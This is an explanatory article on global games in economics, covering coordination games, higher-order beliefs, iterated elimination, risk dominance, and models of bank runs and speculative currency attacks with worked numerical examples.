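# Global games and why public signals weigh so heavily in coordination

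## What is a coordination game, and why is its outcome hard to predict?

A global game is a mathematical model of people who each want to act only if enough others act, and who each see the underlying situation with a small private error. Economists use global games to study bank runs, currency attacks and other events in which fear of a collapse can cause it. Carlsson and van Damme (1993) introduced the idea in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* to address a difficulty with coordination games, in which each person gains more from an action the more others take it. Such games often have several stable outcomes, and the description of the game doesn't determine which one will occur.

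A depositor who doesn't need her savings this year must decide whether to leave them in the bank. In an example from Dybvig's Nobel lecture, *Multiple Equilibria* (2022), the bank has lent the money to the developer of a half-built shopping centre. The finished building will repay the loan with a profit, but a half-built one would sell for very little. She does better to leave her money in if the other depositors do, but to withdraw if they rush to withdraw, because the bank would then have to sell at a loss. Morris and Shin (2001) model this choice in *Rethinking Multiple Equilibria in Macroeconomic Modeling*. Withdrawing returns what she deposited, while leaving the money in multiplies it by e^(θ − ℓ), where θ measures how good the bank's investment is and ℓ is the share of depositors like her who withdraw early. For the same investment, with θ at 0.5, a deposit of $100 grows to about $165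 if none of them withdraws and shrinks to about $61 if all the others do.

A currency trader can be in much the same position. *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks* (Morris and Shin, 1998) describes a government that has pegged its currency above the market rate. For a fixed cost, a trader can sell the currency short (borrow it and sell it, hoping to buy it back cheaper). If enough traders do this, defending the peg costs the government more than the peg is worth to it, the currency falls, and each seller gains the fall minus the fixed cost. If too few do it, the peg holds and the sellers lose the fixed cost. So a trader who would attack alongside others won't attack if he expects to be the only one.

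### The investment game

Both stories have the structure of a small game that *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) takes from Carlsson and van Damme. Two people decide at the same time whether to invest. Staying out pays 0. Investing pays θ if the other person also invests and θ − 1 if not. The number θ, which economists call the state or the fundamentals, represents the underlying condition that affects payoffs, such as a bank's solvency or the strength of a peg.

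| Payoff to one player | The other invests | The other stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | θ | θ − 1 |
| Stay out | 0 | 0 |

Suppose for now that both players see θ exactly, and that each knows the other sees it. If θ is below 0, investing loses money even if the other player invests, so both stay out. If θ is above 1, investing makes money even if the other player stays out, so both invest. These two ranges are the dominance regions of the game, the states in which one action is best whatever others do. Currency attacks also have dominance regions. A government may find its peg too expensive to defend even when nobody attacks, or the peg may be so close to the market rate that the profit from a fall in the currency would not cover a trader's costs.

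When θ is between 0 and 1, a player's best choice depends on what the other does. Suppose θ is 0.6. A player who expects the other to invest will also invest, since 0.6 is better than the 0 from staying out. A player who expects the other to stay out will also stay out, since investing alone would yield −0.4. "Both invest" and "both stay out" are therefore both equilibria, meaning that neither player gains by changing strategy alone. In a third equilibrium, each player invests with probability 0.4, which leaves the other indifferent. Economists usually ignore this one because it is unstable, in that a slight rise or fall in either player's confidence that the other will invest leads both to invest or both to stay out, respectively.

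Coordination games are hard to predict because of strategic complementarity, which means that one person's gain from acting rises with the number of others who act. In the table, the gain from investing rises from θ − 1 to θ if the partner also invests. (Under strategic substitutes the gain falls instead, as when each extra driver makes a road less worth taking.) The depositor's problem has the same property and the same numbers. On Morris and Shin's logarithmic scale of satisfaction, withdrawing gives her 0 and leaving the money in gives her θ − ℓ, which is θ if everyone else stays and θ − 1 if everyone else withdraws.

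Both players do better when both invest, but this does not guarantee that they will. One argument for predicting investment is that the two would agree to invest if they could talk, and since both know this, they don't need to talk. Carlsson and van Damme (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, doubt this argument because it comes close to assuming that the pair chooses as a single decision-maker, when the question is what each would do alone. They ask the reader to imagine a bet that wins $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet and loses $90,000 if the stranger declines. Accepting makes sense only for someone at least 90 per cent sure that the stranger will accept, and they suspect that many people would hesitate even after talking to him.

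Their bet is the investment game at θ = 0.1, with payoffs in units of $100,000. At θ = 0.9 the amounts are swapped, with $90,000 to win and $10,000 to lose, and most people would presumably accept. Yet the equilibria are the same in both cases. Game theorists had by then devised refinements, extra tests meant to rule out implausible equilibria, but none of them helps here because each equilibrium is strict. This means that a player who departs from it alone is definitely worse off, and strict equilibria pass all the established tests. People will surely coordinate more readily at 0.9 than at 0.1, but the standard theory could not account for this.

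### What players know about each other

The middle range has two equilibria when θ is common knowledge, that is, when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A figure read aloud at a meeting becomes common knowledge among those present, but if it is whispered to each of them separately, each knows it without knowing that the others do. Morris and Shin's account of currency attacks rests on this difference. All traders may know that a currency is sound without all of them knowing that the others know it, and a trader who is unsure of the others may sell a currency he believes in. He sells because of a higher-order belief, which is a belief about what others believe, or about what they believe others believe. A depositor who trusts her bank may likewise withdraw her money because she thinks her neighbours distrust it.

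In the models, people learn about the state through signals. A private signal, x, is one person's own noisy observation of the state, unseen by others, such as an analyst's own reading of a bank's accounts. A public signal, y, is a noisy observation that everyone sees, and that everyone knows everyone sees, such as a published central bank estimate. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, write them as

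x = θ + ε and y = θ + η,

where ε and η are random errors that average zero and follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. Each person draws her own ε, while everybody shares the same η. A public signal can be badly wrong. What makes it public is its audience.

Precision measures how good a signal is. It equals one divided by the variance of the signal's error, and the usual letters are α for the public signal and β for private ones. An error with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a variance of 0.01 and so a precision of 100; double the standard deviation and the precision drops to 25. A person with both signals and no other information estimates the state by weighting each signal by its precision:

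estimate of θ = (αy + βx) / (α + β).

If the published figure is 0.4 with precision 25 and her own reading is 0.7 with precision 100, her estimate of θ is 0.64. A signal's precision determines how much weight she gives it when estimating θ. In a coordination game she also needs to know how much the signal reveals about other people's beliefs, which its precision does not measure.

Models of beliefs about beliefs about beliefs stay simple because a player's signal fixes her entire hierarchy of beliefs, as Levin (2006) explains in *Coordination and Higher Order Uncertainty*. If she knows how the errors in signals arise, she can use her own signal to form beliefs about θ, about other players' signals, and about what those players believe about hers. Levin also points out a drawback, that two players with the same view of the fundamentals can never differ in their view of each other.

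### Self-fulfilling panics and sunspots

Economists had models with two equilibria well before 1993, and many were embarrassed by them. Dybvig recalls the introductory macroeconomics course teaching that a model without a unique equilibrium is not a real economic model, because "you can't do prediction". He thinks that lesson was wrong, and that several equilibria can be a finding about the world rather than a flaw in the theory. The standard example is his own paper with Douglas Diamond, *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (1983). It deliberately assumes that the bank's assets carry no risk, since everybody already knew that a bank with bad loans can fail. In the model, a healthy bank can also fail simply because its depositors expect it to, and the shift in expectations that starts the run "could depend on almost anything".

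This raises the question of why people would deposit at all if they expect a run. Diamond and Dybvig answered that people will accept a small chance of a run in return for the bank's services, and that a random event which everyone observes could decide whether the run happens. They drew on Cass and Shell's *Do Sunspots Matter?* (1983), which asks whether self-fulfilling prophecies can have real effects in an economy of fully rational people. A "sunspot" in this sense is a signal that has no bearing on the fundamentals but that people coordinate on anyway. *They Called It a Sunspot*, a history from the Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET), traces the name to a conversation between Karl Shell and Clive Granger, who was reading the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons. The name is slightly unfortunate because Jevons believed that real sunspots affected the harvest, which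 would make them part of the fundamentals.

A coin toss that both players watch on television can serve as a sunspot in the investment game. Suppose θ is 0.6 and each player plans to invest after heads and stay out after tails. After heads, a player who expects the other to invest gets 0.6 by investing and 0 by staying out. After tails, a player who expects the other to stay out gets 0 by staying out and −0.4 by investing. Neither wants to deviate, so the coin determines whether they invest even though it has nothing to do with returns. The same reasoning works for a coin that lands tails 1% or 99% of the time, so outside the dominance regions the model is compatible with any frequency of panic.

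Morris and Shin objected that, in explanations of this kind, the change in beliefs that moves everyone from one equilibrium to the other comes from outside the model. The theory also gives no reason why panics should strike weak banks more often than strong ones, as most people believe they do. Many economists assumed such a link, but they could not derive it from the theory. In their work on currencies, Morris and Shin added that these models do not explain the timing of attacks. By most accounts, they note, the currencies of the European Exchange Rate Mechanism were open to a successful attack for at least two years before the crises of the early 1990s, and the Mexican peso for perhaps a year before its own. A model with two equilibria allows an attack on any day in those periods.

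Multiple equilibria weakened policy advice most, though some advice still held. In the Diamond and Dybvig model, full deposit insurance removes the reason to run, because depositors know they will be repaid. A guarantee can do the same in the investment game. At θ = 0.6, a lone investor loses 0.4. If a guarantor promises to refund the whole loss, neither player has a reason to stay out, and if both invest, the guarantor pays nothing. If the guarantor promises to refund only half, a lone investor still loses 0.2, so both equilibria survive. Dybvig makes the corresponding point about capped insurance. When Continental Illinois failed, many uninsured depositors ran, and the regulators ended up covering most of them anyway, so they bore the full cost of insurance but got only part of its benefit.

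Economists struggled to predict the effect of measures that make a panic less attractive without ruling it out. Morris and Shin work through the example of a charge on early withdrawals. If the charge is 10 per cent and θ is common knowledge, the range of θ with two equilibria moves from between 0 and 1 to between about −0.11 and 0.89. A bank with θ between 0.89 and 1 becomes safe from runs, and a bank with θ just below 0, whose depositors would certainly have fled, now has a chance of keeping them. But if θ is between 0 and 0.89, a run is possible with or without the charge, and the model gives no way to tell whether the charge makes it less likely. Economists had the same problem when they argued over whether a tax on currency trading would discourage speculative attacks.

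### From 1993 to 2003

Morris and Shin attributed the difficulty of predicting the outcome to two assumptions that modellers had made for convenience: that the state is common knowledge, and that in equilibrium each person is certain what the others will do. In a global game, people instead receive slightly noisy private signals of the state, so they can no longer be certain what the others will do. The main steps in developing this approach took ten years.

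- 1993: Carlsson and van Damme define a global game, in which chance draws the payoffs and each player observes the draw with some noise. For two players with two actions each, they prove that as the noise vanishes the players must choose the risk-dominant action. In a symmetric game, this is the best action for someone who thinks the other player equally likely to do either thing.
- 1998: Morris and Shin carry the method over to a large crowd of currency traders and find a single critical state, below which an attack always comes and above which it never does. Two years later Heinemann and Illing (2000), in *Speculative Attacks*, show that the result holds even if traders may condition on sunspots.
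- 2002: Morris and Shin turn to public signals and show that a more precise one can leave people worse off when they also have private information.
- 2003: the survey that Morris and Shin had circulated since 2000 appears in print. In the same year, as *Global Games with Strategic Substitutes* records, Frankel, Morris and Pauzner extend the 1993 result to games of strategic complementarity with many players and many actions.

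## Why do slightly noisy private signals produce a single threshold?

Van Damme and Carlsson showed that only one of the two equilibria remains when each player of the investment game sees θ with a small private error instead of exactly. Morris and Shin give a short proof for this game that uses only the dominance regions and one equation.

θ can be any real number, with every value equally likely. No ordinary probability distribution has this property, but a player's beliefs are well defined once she has a signal, and the starting distribution hardly matters when the errors are small. Each player sees only a private signal x, whose error has standard deviation σ, so her estimate of θ is x. The difference between her signal and her partner's combines two independent errors, so her beliefs about her partner's signal are centred on x with a standard deviation of √2σ. If σ is 0.1 and her signal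 is 0.6, she is 95 per cent sure that her partner's signal lies between about 0.32 and 0.88.

Suppose her partner uses a threshold strategy with cutoff k, which means that he invests if his signal is above k and otherwise stays out. She puts the chance that he stays out at Φ((k − x)/(√2σ)), where Φ is the normal distribution function, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given number. Investing pays θ, less 1 if the partner stays out, so she expects it to pay

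x − Φ((k − x)/(√2σ)).

This rises with x, both because a higher signal means a better state and because it makes a high signal for her partner more likely. Her best reply is therefore a threshold strategy as well. Its cutoff, b(k), is the signal at which she expects to break even, the value of x that solves

x = Φ((k − x)/(√2σ)).

### Eliminating strategies round by round

A player stays out if her signal is below 0 and invests if it is above 1, whatever she expects her partner to do. Each player can work this out about the other, so the worst she can expect is a partner who invests only when his signal is above 1. If σ is 0.1 and her own signal is 0.9, she puts the chance that his is below 1 at 76 per cent, so investing earns her at least 0.90 − 0.76 = 0.14 on average, and she invests. With a signal of about 0.85, she would break even in this worst case. Nobody with a higher signal than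 that stays out, and once both players know this, the worst either can expect is a partner who invests only above 0.85. Investing then has a positive expected payoff at any signal above about 0.75.

The same reasoning works in reverse, starting from low signals. The best a player with a low signal can hope for is a partner who invests at every signal above 0. Even with such a partner, she loses by investing if her signal is below 0.15. Game theorists call this procedure iterated elimination of dominated strategies. In each round, they discard every strategy that does worse than some other strategy against everything the partner might still do.

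| Round | Stay out if the signal is below | Invest if the signal is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 14 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

The argument holds even if the partner uses a strategy without a cutoff. Because of strategic complementarity, the worst he can do to an investor is stay out wherever the earlier rounds still allow it, which is a threshold strategy.

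The upper bound falls in every round and the lower bound rises, because b(k) increases with k. Each must come to rest at a cutoff that is the best reply to itself. Putting x = k in the equation gives k = Φ(0), which is one half, and there is no other solution. So both bounds converge on 0.5, and the only strategy left is to invest above 0.5 and stay out below it. (At exactly 0.5 a player is indifferent.)

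The size of the error drops out of that last step, so a smaller σ makes the bounds move more slowly but doesn't change where they converge. When σ is 0.01, the second round lowers the upper bound only from 1 to 0.97, and the bounds need more than a hundred rounds to come within 0.01 of one half. With no error, the bounds stay at 0 and 1, and the game again has its original two equilibria.

### Risk dominance

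A player whose signal is exactly 0.5 thinks her partner is equally likely to invest or stay out, so the selected action is the risk-dominant one. Investing against such a partner earns an average of 0.1 at θ = 0.6 and loses 0.1 at θ = 0.4. The theory now predicts that both players will decline the bet with a stranger at θ = 0.1 and accept the one at θ = 0.9, two cases the older refinements could not distinguish.

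When payoffs differ between the players, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's criterion multiplies what each player would lose by departing alone from an equilibrium. The equilibrium with the larger product is risk dominant. Suppose joint investment pays one player 0.8 and the other 0.3, a lone investor gets 1 less, and staying out pays 0. Departing from "both invest" costs the players 0.8 and 0.3, and the product is 0.24. Departing from "both stay out" costs them 0.2 and 0.7, and the product is 0.14. Investment is therefore risk dominant, even though the second player would lose more by departing from "both stay out" than from "both invest".

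Yildiz (2010), in his MIT lecture notes *Global Games*, sets out the general two-player theorem. It requires a continuous path of possible payoffs from the game in question to one where the selected action is dominant, and the action must be risk dominant all along the path. The investment game meets this condition automatically. Elimination starts in the dominance region and proceeds along the path.

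The outcome that noise selects can be worse for both players than the alternative. When θ is between 0 and 0.5, both would gain if both invested, but with small errors in their signals, both almost always stay out.

### The marginal person in a crowd

With many players, the payoff from investing is θ − ℓ, as it was for the depositor, but ℓ is now the share of the other players who stay out. If all the others use cutoff k, the share a player expects to stay out equals the probability that a given other player's signal is below k. The equation for b(k) and the cutoff of 0.5 are therefore the same as before.

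The crowd version makes it easier to see where the one half comes from. A person whose signal is exactly at the cutoff knows roughly what θ is, but she considers every rank in the crowd, from most pessimistic to most optimistic, equally likely for herself. Suppose σ is 0.1 and her signal is 0.5. Fewer than 16 per cent of the others have higher signals only if θ is below 0.4. Her signal would then be more than 0.1 too high, which has a 16 per cent chance. The same holds for any other percentage, so she treats the share of others who will invest as uniformly distributed between none and all of them.

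In a wide class of games with two actions and identical players, the threshold is therefore the θ at which the average gain from acting is zero, giving equal weight to every possible share of others acting. Morris and Shin call the action that is best under this uniform belief Laplacian, after Laplace's advice to treat unknown possibilities as equally likely. Their proof works for errors of any size and almost any distribution, including lopsided ones, if all values of θ are equally likely before the signals arrive and each person's payoff depends on her own signal. With other prior beliefs, or payoffs that depend on θ itself, the threshold approaches the same value as the errors shrink.

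In a very large crowd individual errors cancel out, so θ alone determines how many people invest. With σ at 0.1, the share is 16 per cent at θ = 0.4 and 84 per cent at θ = 0.6. With σ at 0.01, it rises from 2 per cent at θ = 0.48 to 98 per cent at θ = 0.52. Two players can still fail to coordinate, and at θ = 0.6 with σ at 0.1, exactly one invests about 27 per cent of the time.

### Almost common knowledge

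Oddly, the dominance regions matter even to players who are sure that θ is nowhere near them. Suppose σ is 0.001 and both players see 0.4. Each is 99 per cent sure that θ is above 0.2, 99 per cent sure that the other is 99 per cent sure of it, and so on for about sixty levels, by Morris and Shin's formula. If it were common knowledge that θ exceeded 0.2, both could reasonably invest, but it is not, and both stay out.

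Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, had already shown that a long but finite chain of "I know that you know" can lead to very different behaviour from common knowledge. Weinstein and Yildiz (2007), in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*, retell his example with the payoffs of the investment game. The state is −0.4 or 0.4 with equal probability, and only player 1 sees which. If it is 0.4, her computer sends player 2 a message. His computer confirms receipt, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. The network loses each message with probability one half, and the exchange stops at the first loss. Each player knows how many messages his or her own computer has sent and received, and then decides.

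Player 1 stays out if θ is −0.4. If player 2 has received nothing, he thinks it two-thirds likely that θ is −0.4 and that player 1 is staying out, so he stays out too. Now suppose θ is 0.4 and player 1 has sent her message but had no reply. The network lost either her message or his answer, and it is twice as likely to have lost her message, because his answer could get lost only if her message had arrived. So she thinks it two-thirds likely that he received nothing and is staying out. Investing would earn her at most 0.4 − 0.67 = −0.27 on average, so she stays out. The same reasoning applies to a player 2 who has received only one message, then to a player 1 who has received only one confirmation, and so on, so nobody invests however many messages get through.

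A more reliable network does not help the players coordinate on investing when θ is 0.4. Even if only one message in a hundred is lost, a player who hears nothing further thinks there is a 50.25 per cent chance that the lost message was her own last one. To invest, she would have to be at least 60 per cent sure that her partner will. If θ were 0.6, she would need to be only 40 per cent sure, so the chain of eliminations would stop and both might invest. With a reliable network, then, the chain can rule out only the action that is not risk dominant, as in the global game.

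Later papers changed how the messages travel. *Faulty Communication* finds that coordination still fails when messages are timed more realistically, and when more than two players meet publicly but never all at once. In *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003), a mediator informs both players in the same way, and they can coordinate on the riskier and more rewarding action if messages fail rarely enough. The investment game shows why this could work. If the mediator tells each player separately that θ is 0.4, and one message in a hundred fails, a player who hears from him is 99 per cent sure that her partner has heard too, so players who receive the message can rely on each other.

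In a global game no group of this kind exists. Suppose everyone with a signal of at least 0.4 plans to invest. The member whose signal is exactly 0.4 thinks there is an even chance that her partner is outside the group, but she needs to be 60 per cent sure that he will invest. She drops out, and those with signals just above hers then drop out for the same reason. The group stops shrinking only when its lowest signal reaches 0.5, where an even chance is enough to justify investing. Morris and Shin express this using common p-belief, a weaker form of common knowledge due to Dov Monderer and Dov Samet, in which everyone believes something with probability at least p, believes with probability at least p that everyone does, and so on without end. In their example, for any p above one half, it is never common p-belief that θ exceeds any given number.

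The same unravelling can happen without any uncertainty. In another of Morris and Shin's examples, people live along a line, each one's return from investing depends on where she lives, and each cares mostly about what her near neighbours do. Suppose the return from investing is below 0.5 everywhere and below 0 along one stretch. Nobody on that stretch invests. People at its edge have about half their neighbours on it, so they don't invest either, and this spreads until nobody on the line invests, although in many places a community of identical people could have sustained investment. The unravelling happens because each person deals with others whose situation differs slightly from her own, and private errors are one way to create such differences.

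### More players and more actions

The two-player theorem establishes that only one outcome survives as the errors vanish, and that this outcome does not depend on how the errors are distributed. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner (2001), in *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, show that uniqueness holds for any number of players and actions, even when the players' payoffs differ. They rank the actions from low to high and assume that a player wants to choose a higher action both when others do and when the state is higher. They also need dominance regions for the lowest and highest actions.

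The independence from the shape of the noise holds less widely, covering games with two actions and identical players, and symmetric games with two players and three actions. It can hold even when some players' signals are far more precise than others'. Suppose that in a game with three players, investing pays θ if both others invest, θ − 0.8 if one does and θ − 1 if neither does. If a player at the cutoff thinks it equally likely that none, one or two of the others will invest, the cutoff is 0.6. When two of the players have far more precise signals than the third, nobody at the cutoff holds that uniform belief any more. Each of the well-informed players expects both others to invest with probability 0.3, one of them with probability 0.5 and neither with probability 0.2. The third thinks the other two will act alike, and puts the chance that they invest at 0.4. All three still break even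 at 0.6.

However, Frankel and colleagues construct a symmetric game with two players and four actions in which the outcome is still unique but depends on the shape of the noise. The outcome can also depend on the noise in games with only two actions if payoffs differ between players. Morris and Shin cite a currency model that they built with Giancarlo Corsetti and Amil Dasgupta, with one large trader and many small ones. As the noise vanishes, the outcome depends on how good the large trader's information is compared with the small traders'. In such cases, a modeller has to know something about the quality of people's information, even when all of it is very good.

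### Doubts of another kind

Weinstein and Yildiz raise a more basic objection, which applies even to the two-player game. They change one number in the electronic mail game, replacing the state of −0.4 with a state of 1.2, in which investing is dominant. Player 1 therefore invests if θ is 1.2. If player 2 has received nothing, he thinks this state is two-thirds likely, so he invests too. If θ is 0.4 and player 1 gets no reply, she thinks it two-thirds likely that player 2 has received nothing and is investing. Investing then earns her at least 0.4 − 0.33, so she invests. The same reasoning repeats for each further message, as before, so everybody invests at 0.4, whereas everybody stays out at 0.4 in the global game.

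After a long exchange of messages, a player in this version, like one in the original, knows that θ is 0.4, that their partner knows it, and so on, up to a level that rises with the number of messages. The two players differ only in what they believe beyond that level, and those beliefs determine what they do.

The theorem generalises the example. An action is rationalizable if it survives iterated elimination. In any game with a finite set of possible beliefs, Weinstein and Yildiz can make any rationalizable action the only one left by adjusting people's beliefs very slightly, up to any chosen level. They assume that every action would be dominant under some conceivable payoffs. A situation with several possible outcomes is then surrounded by situations that each have only one. This agrees with the global-games result that multiplicity is fragile. But it undermines the choice of the risk-dominant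 action, because someone who knows people's beliefs only up to a finite level cannot tell which of the neighbouring situations they are in. Morris and Shin's own work on public signals provides a more ordinary example, in which small private errors are compatible with a cutoff anywhere between 0 and 1.

One reply is that the altered mail game gives θ an even chance of being 1.2 before any message goes out. Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris count two games as close only if the payoffs in question are almost certain from the start. Weinstein and Yildiz acknowledge that under this stricter standard some nearby game still selects staying out at 0.4, but none selects investing. They accept the standard when people really do receive signals from a process that everyone understands. But they think situations without such a process are common, and that the modeller then invents the starting probabilities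 to describe beliefs that people simply have.

In *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty*, Penta (2013) criticises the assumption that any action might be dominant. This assumption means dropping everything that people commonly know about payoffs, which he considers an unnecessarily demanding test in many settings. If everyone in the mail game knew, and knew that everyone knew, that investing could never be dominant, the chain of reasoning that leads to investment could not start.

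Morris and Shin concede part of the objection. They assume that players have common knowledge of how the errors arise, and they admit that this is hard to defend literally in a theory meant to do without common knowledge of θ. They defend the noise as a manageable way to generate a rich set of beliefs about beliefs. A modeller who predicts the risk-dominant outcome therefore needs to explain why people's doubts have this form. Such an explanation is plausible for traders who each study the same economy, make small separate mistakes and have only vague beliefs to begin with, but much less so for people who share a confident starting view.

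### Does anyone reason this far?

Elimination can take many rounds of reasoning. With σ at 0.1, a player whose signal is 0.55 needs nine rounds to be sure that she should invest, and each round adds a layer to her beliefs about her partner's beliefs. More accurate signals require more rounds, because each round rules out a smaller range of signals. If people stop after five rounds, the argument doesn't determine what anyone with a signal between 0.36 and 0.64 should do.

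Morris and Shin point out that a much simpler rule leads to the same behaviour. A player estimates θ from her signal, supposes that the share of others investing is equally likely to be anything from none to all, and picks the better action. She then invests exactly when her signal is above 0.5. Her supposition is wrong away from the cutoff. At a signal of 0.7 with σ at 0.1, for example, she should expect about 92 per cent of the others to invest, but under the rule she expects half. This error makes her underrate the investment, but she still invests.

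The rule shows that equilibrium behaviour needn't involve deep reasoning, but not that people actually follow the rule. Morris and Shin offer it mainly as a short cut for economists finding the outcome. People might just as easily start from a more optimistic guess. If everyone expected seven in ten of the others to invest, they would all use a cutoff of 0.3, and those with signals just above it would lose money because only about half of the others would invest.

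Such people could still correct themselves without any theory, if each person responds to what the others did last time. The best reply to a crowd that uses a cutoff of 0.3 is a cutoff of about 0.35, the best reply to that is higher again, and the sequence converges to 0.5. Morris and Shin note that this sort of adjustment mimics iterated elimination when actions are strategic complements. It is a reasonable account of laboratory subjects who repeat a game, though experiments must settle how they actually behave. It is less reasonable for depositors, because most of them will face a run on their bank at most once.

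## How do the models explain currency attacks and bank runs?

A trader deciding whether to sell a pegged currency has to predict what the government and the other traders will do. In Morris and Shin's currency model, the government moves last, after seeing the strength of the economy (θ) and the size of the attack. Defending the peg costs the government more when more traders attack and less when θ is higher. It abandons the peg once this cost reaches the fixed value it places on keeping it. The currency then falls to the rate the market would set without intervention, which is higher when θ is higher.

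Because the government only compares a cost with a benefit, the traders can work out what share of them would have to attack in each state θ to make it abandon the peg. Suppose θ lies between 0 and 1, and this critical share is θ − 0.2 (or zero, if θ is below 0.2). Suppose also that the peg is at 1, the market rate is 0.5 + 0.5θ and selling costs 0.1. The values of θ then fall into three ranges.

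- Below 0.2, the currency is unstable. The government abandons the peg even if nobody attacks.
- Between 0.2 and 0.8, it is ripe for attack. The peg survives if few traders attack and falls if enough of them do, and in that case the sellers make a profit.
- Above 0.8, it is stable. The traders could still break the peg together, but the currency would fall by less than 0.1, so they would lose money by doing so.

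This division goes back to Maurice Obstfeld's *Models of Currency Crises with Self-Fulfilling Features* (1995), which tied the scope for self-fulfilling attacks to the discomfort that speculation causes a government. His main example was high unemployment.

### The state at which the peg falls

If all traders saw θ exactly, either all or none of them would attack in the ripe range. Heinemann and Illing point out that an attack in such an equilibrium always succeeds, so traders never have to weigh the possible gain against the possible loss. They could attack even at θ = 0.79, where each would pay 0.1 to earn 0.105. When traders have only private signals, they must be unsure in some states whether an attack will succeed, and in those states the possible loss matters.

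Morris and Shin give each trader a signal that lies within a small distance of θ. By the elimination argument, there is then a single state θ* below which the peg always falls and above which it always holds. To find it, consider a trader whose signal is exactly at the cutoff. As in the investment game, she thinks the share of others attacking is equally likely to be anything from none to all. Her chance of success is therefore one minus the critical share, and when the errors are small θ* solves

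(1 − critical share at θ*) × (fall in the currency at θ*) = cost of selling.

In the example, θ* is about 0.64. The critical share there is 0.44, so she has a 56 per cent chance of gaining 0.18. Her expected gain is about 0.1, the same as the amount she pays.

Morris and Shin got this condition wrong in their 1998 paper. They reasoned that the marginal trader would think θ equally likely to be on either side of θ*, so they put her chance of success at one half. But her signal is not exactly at θ*. The gap between the two shrinks only in proportion to the errors, so her chance of success doesn't approach one half. Frank Heinemann corrected the mistake in a published comment in 2000, and Morris and Shin adopted his version in their survey. Because the critical share drops out of the formula when the chance is set at one half, they had concluded in 1998 that the amount of speculative money hardly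 matters when traders are well informed, and that direct controls on capital would therefore do little. The critical share stays in the correct formula, so the amount of money does matter.

A single threshold partly explains when attacks happen. A currency with θ at 0.7 is ripe for attack, but speculators leave it alone. If the economy slowly weakens, they attack once θ falls below 0.64, long before the government would have abandoned the peg on its own. A peg could spend two years in the ripe range before anyone attacked it.

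Morris and Shin also suggest that news can trigger an attack when traders interpret it in slightly different ways. Many people blamed the Mexican crisis of 1994 on rumours of political trouble in the state of Chiapas. In Morris and Shin's account, such rumours could start an attack even if no investor thought they revealed anything about the economy, because they could end the common knowledge that the peg was sustainable. This explanation goes beyond their model, in which traders never have common knowledge of θ. It assumes that traders first have common knowledge that θ = 0.5 and leave the peg alone, then lose that common knowledge. At θ = 0.7, the same rumour would not start an attack.

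### What moves the threshold

With a single threshold, economists can calculate how a tax on currency trading, or any other change, affects the risk of an attack.

| Change to the example | Peg falls below θ = |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.64 |
| Selling costs 0.2 instead of 0.1 | 0.46 |
| Traders have twice as much money | 0.73 |
| New reserves raise the critical share by 0.1 | 0.60 |
| Signals can be wrong by up to 0.05 | 0.66 |

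A higher cost of selling protects the peg, but Morris and Shin warn that a small tax has the least effect where a collapse would be most drastic. They derived this from the faulty formula, though the corrected one gives the same pattern in the example. Raising the cost by 0.01 lowers the threshold by about 0.022, but by only about 0.015 if the currency would fall twice as far, because the tax is then small relative to the gain from a successful attack.

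A larger amount of speculative money ("hot money" that moves quickly between countries in search of profit) has the opposite effect. The government responds to the total amount sold, so when traders have twice as much money, half as large a share of them can break the peg.

New reserves can prevent an attack even when they are too small to withstand one. Suppose θ is 0.62. Without the new reserves, almost everyone attacks and the peg falls. With them, almost nobody attacks and the peg holds, so the government never has to use them. They could not have stopped a full attack, since sales by 52 per cent of traders would still break the peg. But they deter a trader who was just willing to sell. At θ = 0.64, her chance of success drops from 56 to 46 per cent, so she stays out. Traders with slightly worse signals then expect fewer sellers and stay out too, and this continues down to 0.60. Morris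 and Shin conclude that, when signals are very precise, reserves prevent attacks only by building confidence. They cite as an example a line of credit that Argentina had arranged with foreign banks.

The last row of the table concerns the quality of private information. Attacks succeed in the worse states, where the currency also falls further, so a trader with an imprecise signal expects to gain more from selling. Heinemann and Illing show that less precise private signals always raise the threshold if the state and the signals are uniformly distributed. A sufficiently opaque policy could even cause attacks in the stable range. By transparency they mean better private information for each trader, not an announcement to all of them at once.

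### The regime-change game

Later work often uses a simpler version, the regime-change game, in which the regime may be a peg, a bank or a government. It falls if the share of people attacking reaches θ. An attacker gets 1 − c if the regime falls and −c if it survives, where c is the cost of attacking. Those who don't attack get 0. The state θ is therefore the critical share itself, and the prize for a successful attack no longer depends on it. If θ is 0 or less, the regime falls without any attack, and if θ is above 1, it survives any attack. In between, if everyone knew θ, the regime could either fall or survive.

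Corsetti, Dasgupta and colleagues (2004), in *Does One Soros Make a Difference?*, derive the threshold from two equations. Suppose people have only private signals, with normally distributed errors of standard deviation σ, and attack if their signal is below x*. At the threshold θ*, the share of people with signals below x* must be just large enough to bring the regime down:

Φ((x* − θ*)/σ) = θ*.

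A person whose signal is exactly x* must expect to break even, so her chance of success must equal the cost:

Φ((θ* − x*)/σ) = c.

The expressions inside the brackets are the same number with opposite signs, so the two probabilities add up to one. It follows that

θ* = 1 − c.

If c is 0.3, the regime falls whenever θ is below 0.7. With σ at 0.1, people attack if their signal is below about 0.75. Someone with exactly that signal sees a 30 per cent chance that θ is below 0.7, just enough to justify paying 0.3 for a prize of 1. At θ = 0.6, about 94 per cent of people attack, more than the 60 per cent they need. At θ = 0.8, about 32 per cent attack, the regime survives, and each of them loses 0.3. So the model allows for failed attacks, which never happen in equilibrium when everyone sees θ.

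The size of the errors affects x* but not θ*, for the same reason as in the investment game. The result depends on people having no public information, and a public signal can make several outcomes possible again.

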